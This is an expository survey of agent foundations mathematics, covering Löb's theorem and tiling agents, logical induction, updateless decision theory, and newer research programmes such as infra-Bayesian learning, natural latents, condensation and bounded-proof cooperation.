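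*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45. These logics satisfy close relatives of the three derivability conditions, and adding self-referential sentences makes them inconsistent. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics, so the paper concludes that those models do not suit agents that reason about themselves. It offers two replacement logics.

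### Successors with weaker theories

One repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, is strong enough to justify trusting many of PA's safety proofs. Safe(b) says that no disaster ever follows from b. If it is false, a long enough calculation will reveal the disaster, and that calculation can be turned into a proof in PA that Safe(b) is false. So if PA is consistent and proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true. An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore build one that uses PA.

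The drawback is that the levels run out. An agent that starts with PA+10 can have a chain of only ten successors, because the last one uses PA and cannot approve another. Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that, in general, a mathematical system can only prove the soundness of weaker systems. An AI built this way would lose mathematical strength every time it improved itself.

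Herreshoff found a way to make the descent endless, known as Marcello's waterfall. It uses a search that nobody expects to succeed, such as a search for a contradiction in set theory. The nth theory has an axiom saying that the next theory is sound unless the search has succeeded within n steps. The nth theory can also prove that the first n steps found nothing, so it can prove that the next theory is sound. None of the theories can prove that the search will never succeed, so none can rule out that the chain is finite.

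### The procrastination paradox

The waterfall leads to the opposite failure, in which the agents trust their successors too much. Suppose that at least one agent in an endless chain must press a button, no matter when. Each agent presses it unless its theory proves that a later agent will. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ, which proves that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Agent n can then reason as follows.

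1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent n+1 leaves it alone, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will press it.
3. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in that case a later agent will press it.
4. Either way, some agent after n will press the button.

Agent n therefore leaves it alone. Every other agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

Each theory has proved something false without being inconsistent. They prove that somebody presses the button at some time, without naming the time. That sentence can be true in nonstandard models of PA, where the time is one of the extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that in any infinite sequence of theories that extend PA, where each proves the next one sound, every theory proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

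*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) treats the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle as the two ways simple designs fail. Giving less weight to later events would probably remove the paradox, because delay would then reduce the value of the outcome. But a flourishing civilization that ended at some sufficiently distant date would then count as almost as good as one that lasted forever.

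### Repairs that avoid both failures

According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, two later constructions avoid both problems. The first is the consistency waterfall, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound. By the argument given above for PA+1, consistency is enough for an agent to trust a claim that nothing bad will ever happen. But it doesn't justify trusting a claim that something will eventually happen, because no finite calculation can refute such a claim. An agent in this chain therefore has no reason to believe that somebody else will press the button.

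The second is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a name, K, for a number that nobody specifies, and an axiom for each formula φ:

if K > 0 and this theory proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

Löb's theorem does not apply here because it needs the same sentence on both sides, and the number drops by one. The axioms are true whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, they require nothing. If the theory is sound when K is n, then whatever it proves about K is true of n, which is what the axioms require when K is n + 1.

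An agent of this kind takes an action only if the theory proves that the action is safe for the next K steps. If its successor follows the same rule and acts, the theory has proved the successor's action safe for K steps, so by the axiom the action is safe for K − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which brings the total to K, so the agent can approve a successor exactly as strong as itself. The agent also cannot procrastinate, because a proof that somebody will press the button within K steps must cover the case where K is 0 and no later agent has time to press it.

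This repair has faults too. The agent proves only that its actions are safe for some finite number of steps. People outside the system can conclude that the actions are safe forever, since the proof works for every K, but the agent can't. The agent also can't always trust its own theorems. If it finds a record in its memory that its theory has proved a sentence φ that doesn't mention K, the axiom guarantees only that φ is true if K > 0. K might be 0, so the agent can't conclude that φ is true. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* counts this kind of everyday self-trust among the things researchers still wanted. It also concedes that dissatisfaction with the existing models was "insufficiently articulated", since both of the original problems had solutions.

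Other results also had limits. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), the agents that tile are "meliorizers", which start with a fallback plan and depart from it only for a provable improvement. They do not look for the best plan, and the environment must have properties that they can prove. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) put a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" into a working proof assistant. This required assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove there is one. A polymorphic version needed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

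Work on proof-based tiling did not end in an impossibility theorem. The repairs did what they were designed to do, but they relied on devices that did not look much like a general account of why one agent should trust another.

### What changes when beliefs come in degrees

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The proof of the theorem uses the second derivability condition, which says that if PA proves both φ → ψ and φ, it also proves ψ. This condition fails when "PA proves φ" is replaced with "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 99%". If an agent is 99% sure of φ → ψ and 99% sure of φ, the laws of probability guarantee only that it is at least 98% sure of ψ. The guaranteed probability drops with each use of the condition, so the proof no longer reaches its conclusion.

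In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that an agent can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. Let P(φ) be the probability the agent gives to φ. Under their reflection principle, if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then the agent is certain that it does. They used a fixed point theorem from topology to prove that probabilities can obey both this principle and the ordinary laws of probability.

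The gap between "almost exactly" and "exactly" prevents a paradox. Take a sentence L equivalent to "P(L) is less than ½". If P(L) were below ½, the agent would be certain of this, hence certain of L, and P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above ½, the agent would be certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0. So P(L) must be exactly ½, and the agent can never be sure whether it is below ½.

The result shows that such probabilities exist, but no program can compute them. Fallenstein also found in 2014 that agents who rely on them can still procrastinate, so changing from proofs to probabilities did not solve the problem by itself.

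Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, apply the same idea to programs. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, causes no contradiction, because the oracle answers at random and the program outputs 1 half of the time. Agents with such an oracle can have hypotheses about a world that contains agents like themselves, which earlier probabilistic models of agents could not handle.

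Reflective oracles make the problem too easy when used as a basis for tiling, though. Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's agent foundations team and first author on *Understanding Trust*, objects that they let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Agents that can do this don't need abstract reasons to trust their successors, because they can look up what the successors will do.

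### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor introduced logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty, in 2016. It starts from a traditional argument for the laws of probability. If your probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer you bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee that you lose money.

As Demski and colleagues explain, the argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. That assumption makes little sense for mathematical facts, because a bookmaker who calculates faster will know consequences of your beliefs that you have not worked out. Logical induction therefore requires only that your beliefs be hard to exploit.

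The definition of a logical inductor uses a market in sentences of arithmetic, where a share in φ pays 1 if φ turns out to be true. The price on day n, Pₙ(φ), serves as the probability of φ. A slow search for proofs gradually settles more sentences. A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides what to buy and sell each day, which means its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

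The 2016 paper gives an algorithm for such prices. Each day it pools the strategies of a growing number of traders and searches for prices at which the pool cannot profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm is computable but far too slow for practical use.

Gödel's theorem still applies to a logical inductor that learns from PA's proofs, but limits it less. The probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" never settles at 1, because PA does not prove that sentence, but it does not settle at 0 either. If a program sets a length for each day, the inductor also becomes increasingly confident over time that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that day's length.

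The paper's self-trust theorem is the counterpart of what Löb's theorem denies to PA. Roughly, for a later day m,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is above p) is at least p,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. In other words, if the inductor learned that it would later be 90% confident of φ, it would already be at least about 90% confident. It can defer to its later self in this way without knowing what the later self will conclude, as the rule about quantifiers requires.

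Taken literally, the formula is false. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "my price on day m is at most p". Given that its price is above p, the sentence is false, so its probability should be 0. The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp boundary at p with a gradual one, so that prices barely above p get very little weight.

The diagonal lemma also supplies the paper's main test for paradox. For each day n, it gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own price on day n is below p. If the prices of these sentences kept falling clearly below p, the sentences would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices kept rising clearly above p, the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore approach p. So understanding logical induction still requires the diagonal lemma, the first step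 in the proof of Löb's theorem, but these arguments don't use the tree models of GL or the fixed-point theorem for modal formulas.

### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

Tiling concerns what a later self will do, so trusting that self's beliefs is not enough. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that researchers knew a fair amount about tiling with proofs for finite chains of delegation, but far less about the probabilistic case. It lists conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would tile, but a logical inductor meets only some of them in the limit. Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, proved a limited result for agents that use logical induction. The result assumes that the first t actions determine the utility to within any chosen margin if t is large enough, which excludes goals like pressing a button at some point.

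The theorems of Demski and colleagues concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Intuitively, such an agent doesn't need to bind its later self, because its later self already acts as the earlier one would wish.

One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes self-modification is then exactly as good as some plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this result unsatisfying because a single calculation has settled everything and no part of the agent has to trust another.

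UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, when the situation arises, which makes it more realistic. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too.

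The main theorem therefore assumes that there are no such traps and that a self-modification changes what the agent does in just one other situation. Suppose that in situation s the agent could modify itself to do a′ in situation s′.

1. By fairness, this is worth as much as pretending to make the modification and then doing a′ in s′ anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best available pair of actions for s and s′.
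3. The best pair is worth no more than the best action in s combined with whatever the agent's own decision rule will choose in s′.
4. The agent knows that it will follow its rule in s′, so it can get this much without modifying itself.

The argument avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent doesn't need to know which action its rule will choose or to prove that the action is safe. The argument depends mostly on line 3, which Demski and colleagues admit resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. It also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations, which is why they want to rebuild it on logical induction. That is difficult because UDT relies on early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

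Demski's January 2026 post *understanding trust project update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which no longer treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work. Instead, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the idea to a suggestion by Garrabrant about communication between instances of a UDT agent.

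*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces line 3 with a weaker assumption. The agent may misjudge its later choices, as long as its average error shrinks to zero as it learns. The paper must then add another condition, for example that the agent's choices in different situations are independent, or that the agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions again and again.

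Some work on proof-based tiling continues. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, and shows that a small change to its acceptance rule restores its self-trust.

### What Demski gave up

In late 2024 Demski advertised for people to work on tiling with him. He called it perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, and said he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. When a reader asked how important the Löbian obstacle was, Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He added that expected value is a better way to look at agents, and that it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to have the system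 prove each of its actions safe.

This abandons the version of the problem in which an agent may act only on proofs and so needs a theory that can prove its own soundness. Researchers still have to work out which properties survive self-modification, and an agent must still trust its successor without predicting what it will do. Demski also made an exception for cooperation between agents, where he thought reasoning like Löb's might still matter, though he hoped to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma, a related result with a shorter proof.

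Demski's claim that probabilistic results can be strong enough is still largely a forecast. The 2025 theorems avoid Löb's theorem, but they rest on assumptions at least as artificial as those of parametric polymorphism, and Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from yielding practical advice. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Demski says the main risk is slow progress, since research this abstract often takes decades to be applied. His stronger argument is that agents who weigh probabilities resemble real decision-makers more closely than agents who wait for proofs.

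His programme has since moved further from logic. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, he says he has put aside trying to perfect decision theory. He now models human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. Applicants must be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency in probability and expected utility, and familiarity with logical induction would be a big plus. Another version of the page lists knowledge of UDT as preferred, and neither version mentions provability logic.

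### Does anyone need to model full self-improvement?

The reader who asked about the Löbian obstacle also doubted that theorists need to deal with AI that can rewrite everything about itself. The reader suggested that it might be easier to assume that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Current deep learning seems to fit that description, because the network does not rewrite the human-written training procedure that adjusts it.

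*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) develops a proof-based version of this idea. A program may modify itself, but each modification must come with a proof that a separate, trusted checker accepts. One can then prove properties of the whole system even though parts of it keep changing. The Löbian obstacle does not prevent this as long as the checker never has to approve its own replacement.

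Demski answered that a fixed top level may not stay in control. When people don't understand the algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would eventually converge to isn't enough either, because any interesting learning system would take too long to get there. The reader replied that good enough guarantees about the whole system would also limit what agents inside it could do, but conceded that people may be far from able to provide them.

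## How much of this logic do today's research programmes use?

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, rapid progress in AI had made Yudkowsky and Soares, who set up the team, increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. The leadership also considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with restricted funding. Garrabrant and the others continued as independent researchers.

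This decision was a judgement on the whole field and on the time available. Garrabrant's main papers of the preceding years do not use provability logic, so the doubts applied to them as much as to any work on Löb's theorem. The decision is therefore poor evidence about which mathematics a newcomer should learn. Papers written since the field turned away from proofs are better evidence.

Shallow Review's *Theory*, a 2025 survey of AI safety research, lists agent foundations, tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda as separate lines of work. They are small; for example, Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on that line, which includes two of the programmes below.

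### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, wants a theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs we would want to build, and that defines what it means for two such agents to be aligned. Kosoy starts from learning theory, the study of how well an algorithm can do when it has to learn about its environment as it goes.

Most guarantees in learning theory assume "realizability", meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so no agent could work with an exact description. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe another difficulty when the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob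 play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H. If both play strategies outside H, each is wrong about the other. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and it remains open despite some progress with reflective oracles.

Kosoy and Pathak mention agents with similar source code as one case where realizability fails. Two FairBots are such agents, and they avoid an endless regress of modelling each other because each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other. Kosoy's approach instead drops the requirement for a complete model of the other agent.

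A hypothesis in this approach only partially describes the environment. For each action it gives a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. On every round the environment may pick any distribution from the set, even the worst one for the agent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing the objects it moves, but the robot can only narrow down people's behaviour to a set of possibilities.

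An agent that knew the true hypothesis h could value each action x by its worst case:

v(x) = the lowest expected reward that any distribution in h(x) gives.

Let V be the highest such value. If one action's average reward is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 and another's is exactly 0.5, the second is better and V is 0.5. A learner doesn't know h at the start. Its regret over T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner eventually does about as well as if it had known h.

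Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's broader theory of this kind. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), it goes beyond ordinary credal sets because each of its basic objects has both a probabilistic part and an offset term.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows only as √T for a large class of problems, but left open when such a learner could run efficiently. Appel and Kosoy then asked which problems are learnable at all. They defined a measure of how much reward an agent can lose because its observations barely distinguish some hypotheses from its current beliefs. A problem is learnable if this measure shrinks fast enough as the observations become more informative and the agent can estimate well enough, but no algorithm can learn the problem at a useful rate if the measure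 shrinks too slowly.

Kosoy and Pathak took up the question of efficiency. They study hypotheses that put linear constraints on the average outcome of each action. A simple version of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that represents the current guess about which average outcomes are possible for which actions.
2. If the guess allows no outcome at all for some action, choose that action to learn more about it. Otherwise, choose the action with the best worst case according to the guess.
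3. Repeat the action for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of n, so most blocks need none. With n close to T^(2/3), regret also grows roughly as T^(2/3). The full algorithm improves this to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time. The paper also proves that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so efficient learners for those are unlikely.

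All this uses linear algebra, convex geometry, probability and complexity theory. The box symbol also appears in provability logic, but here □X means the set of all credal sets over X and is unrelated to proofs.

Appel and Kosoy's method for estimating what the environment will do is the closest link to the older work. It imitates a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to the researchers who developed logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. The total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever, and the odds can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long. But the bets are on observations instead of sentences of arithmetic, so the method doesn't need Gödel's diagonal lemma.

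Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has no textbook of mathematical logic. It names texts on computational complexity, functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory, bandits and reinforcement learning. "Logical Induction" appears only among the bonus materials. Under "Agent foundations" the list has "Functional Decision Theory" and "Embedded Agency", both by MIRI researchers, so students still meet some of the older questions.

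The list is good evidence of what the agenda requires, because Kosoy uses it with research fellows and keeps it more or less up to date. It is weaker evidence of what else might help, because Kosoy described it as flawed when publishing it and had not read every entry from cover to cover.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Two agents can make the same predictions while describing the world in quite different terms, so matching predictions don't guarantee that translation is possible.

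Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent does not observe but uses to account for what it does observe. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
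- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. We can find the temperature from either state alone, to a very good approximation. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the particles in one region from the motion of those in the other.

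Their main theorem, which has a short proof, assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Under that assumption, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. We can compute one copy of it from X₁ and another from X₂. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two copies are too. But the copies are always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. So once we know Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

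Suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which gives the redundancy condition.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the first result is uncertain by only about 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

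The paper uses Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, and two standard measures from information theory, entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence. It doesn't use formal logic, presumably because Alice's guarantee holds for every Bob who satisfies the assumptions, so she doesn't need to know how he works. FairBot, by contrast, needs a proof about the particular program it faces.

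But those assumptions are demanding. The agents must already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to divide what they see into those two parts. Many distributions also have no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem is about understanding, so Alice may be able to translate Bob's concepts perfectly and still have no reason to trust what he does.

### Condensation

Eisenstat, whose limited tiling result for logical induction came up earlier, has since developed a related theory called condensation. It concerns how to divide a description of the world into concepts, and when two people who do this well must arrive at the same concepts.

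Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks keep the answers in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The goal is to keep the total text fetched as short as possible, however much is stored. Copying a fact into several notebooks adds unnecessary text when a clerk has to fetch more than one of them, so shared information is better kept in its own notebook.

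*Elementary condensation*, a post from 2026, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". That makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. We can store the full words separately, at two bits each. We can also store the topic once, tagged for all three words, and then one bit per word. Or we can misfile the topic by tagging it for words 2 and 3 only, so the entry for word 1 has to include the topic again.

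| Question | Least possible cost | Full words, no shared notebook | Topic tagged for all three words | Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system with the topic tagged for all three words reaches the minimum every time. Eisenstat calls such a system a perfect condensation. He proved that in any two perfect condensations of the same data, the notebooks that carry at least a given set of tags hold the same information. A more general theorem limits how much two systems can differ when they are only close to perfect.

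*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) restates the conditions for a perfect condensation. One is that each answer alone must determine the contents of every shared notebook it depends on. The paper also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Putting a natural latent in a notebook with all the tags, and each observation in its own notebook, gives a condensation.

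Demski notes that some data can't be condensed perfectly, or even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computing the clerks must do. He also finds it artificial to assume that visitors ask several questions at once, although the results depend on this. *Elementary condensation* adds that Eisenstat's paper has forty pages of mathematics but no algorithm for finding a good system of concepts. The post uses the cost measure to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, and gets sensible rankings. But it doesn't test the theory's main claim, that two good systems will agree.

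The mathematics is mostly information theory. A second version replaces random variables with strings of 0s and 1s, and entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces a string. That version needs some computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* lists open problems, several of them from probability and statistical physics. One is to explain why two ways of summarising a random walk should match at all when they divide it at different points. None of this work requires the box operator of provability logic.

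### Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Garrabrant has worked on two theories about the structures that agents and variables belong to. The first concerns the boundary between an agent and its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a situation as a matrix. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible states of the environment, and each entry is the resulting outcome. For example, the rows might be "take an umbrella" and "leave it", and the columns "rain" and "sun".

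Game theorists have long used such tables. The new element is the morphism, which transforms one frame into another by mapping the first agent's options to the second agent's options, and the second environment's states to the first environment's states. Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces and usually study them with category theory, the theory of structures and the maps between them.

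The second theory is about causes. Judea Pearl's methods can often infer from statistics which of several variables came first, but someone has to supply the variables. Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason correctly about the wrong variables. Garrabrant therefore starts with only a finite set of possible outcomes, and treats every way of dividing it into groups as a variable.

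A factorization of the set is a collection of variables such that choosing one value for each picks out exactly one outcome. For the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the first bit and the second bit form a factorization. The first bit and the variable "the bits are equal" form another, because each combination of their values also picks out exactly one outcome.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. If the factors are the two bits, the history of "the bits are equal" contains both, so both bits come before it. If the factors are instead the first bit and "the bits are equal", both of those come before the second bit.

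Garrabrant's fundamental theorem states that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent, and that the same holds when we condition on a third variable. Variables that aren't orthogonal can still be independent in one such distribution by coincidence. With two fair coins, for example, the first bit is independent of whether the bits are equal, but it isn't if the second coin is biased. If the first bit in our data is independent of whether the bits are equal, but not of the second bit, this favours the second factorization, in which the second bit comes last.

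Garrabrant, Wache, Eisenstat and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, extend the approach to descriptions at several levels of detail. Causal graphs handle badly the relations between such levels, such as the way the energies of the particles in a gas determine its temperature. They show that no causal graph exactly captures the independences among a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy copy of the average. Their criterion does, because it treats a function of other variables like any other variable.

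These papers use partitions of finite sets, finite probability and some polynomial algebra. Several of the people involved knew provability logic well but found no use for it on these questions.

### Altair's agenda

Altair asks what optimization is, how to measure it, and how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an optimizer. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair describes optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. Altair wants a formal definition that gives sensible answers for test cases such as a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and humans.

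A process that succeeds at optimizing in a wide range of worlds seems to need a model of which world it is in, and so to resemble an agent. Altair wants to prove this as a central theorem, but has not yet done so.

Altair's research uses probability, dynamical systems (the study of how states change over time), computability, and algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Altair has set aside decision theory and game theory, partly because MIRI had already covered them fairly well. Agent foundations used provability logic most in those two subjects, so Altair's questions give little reason to learn it.

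### Neighbouring parts of logic

These programmes still use some logic. Altair relies on computability, and so does the version of condensation that measures information by the shortest program. Kosoy's reading list includes a textbook on lambda calculus (a minimal notation for functions that underlies much of type theory) and one on tree automata (simple machines that process branching structures). The papers described here don't work in type theory itself.

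These subjects partly overlap with provability logic, since self-reference also underlies the classic proofs that no program can solve certain problems. But they are about what programs can compute or express, not about provability. Altair wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, not to build an AI with a proof of its safety. All the researchers above prove theorems about agents, or hope to. Provability logic becomes necessary when the agents themselves act on proofs, and none of these programmes involves such agents.

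How much of this logic today's programmes use depends partly on which questions people chose. Counting programmes shows where researchers work, but may miss open problems that few people are working on. The theorems above do not tell an agent whether to trust its successor, which Demski's work on tiling still addresses, or whether to cooperate with a program whose code it has read, which is a question in open-source game theory. For someone who wants to join one of the programmes above, though, the papers show clearly how much of this logic it uses.

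| Programme | Core mathematics | Neighbouring logic | Depth of provability logic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | Learning theory, probability, convex geometry, functional analysis, complexity theory | Lambda calculus and tree automata, as background | None |
| Natural latents | Bayes nets, information theory | None | None |
| Condensation | Information theory, Bayes nets | Computability, in the version that uses shortest programs | None |
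| Cartesian frames | Matrices, category theory | None | None |
| Finite factored sets and factored space models | Partitions of finite sets, probability, polynomials | None | None |
| Altair's agenda | Probability, dynamical systems, algorithmic information theory | Computability | None |

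## Where does Löb's theorem still produce results?

Researchers who still study agents that act on proofs mostly work in open-source game theory. The original FairBot and PrudentBot need an unlimited search for proofs, so most newer results concern programs whose search is limited.

### Cooperation with a limited search

One version of FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters, and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if k is large enough. They can seem certain to defect, because each appears to wait for a proof about the other until both searches run out. Andrew Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for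 the right one.

The usual form of Löb's theorem does not prove this, because it requires □p → p and the program's definition yields only □ₖp → p, where □ₖ means "there is a proof of at most k characters that". A proof longer than k characters would not make the program cooperate. Critch therefore proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of the program with limit k cooperate". If PA proves the single statement that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

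The proof follows the ten lines given earlier for Löb's theorem, but keeps track of lengths. If a proof of φ → ψ has a characters and a proof of φ has b, then ψ has a proof of a + b + c characters, where c is a constant. Checking a proof inside PA also takes extra characters. These additions stay small because PA proves one general statement about all large k, using a proof of fixed length. Deriving the statement for a particular k takes only a few more lines containing the number k, which has about log k digits. A limit of a trillion characters, for example, is a number with 13 digits. As k grows, the proofs take up an ever smaller share of the limit.

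Critch then extended the result to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must search longer when its opponent's code is longer, and must cooperate if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits exceed a threshold. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of this work in 2019.

To follow the proof, a reader needs the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma from what we have called working command, but not GL's trees or the fixed-point theorem. Critch expected other modal agents, and perhaps all of GL's theorems, to have bounded counterparts, but finding one for PrudentBot has turned out to be difficult.

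### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, listed ten open problems about such programs. They had human institutions in mind as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. They argued that modeling designers as being in equilibrium makes little sense if the designers cannot foresee how a single match will end.

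Two of their programs have opposite defaults. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limited search. CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Even against DefectBot, CupodBot's move depends on the search limit. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

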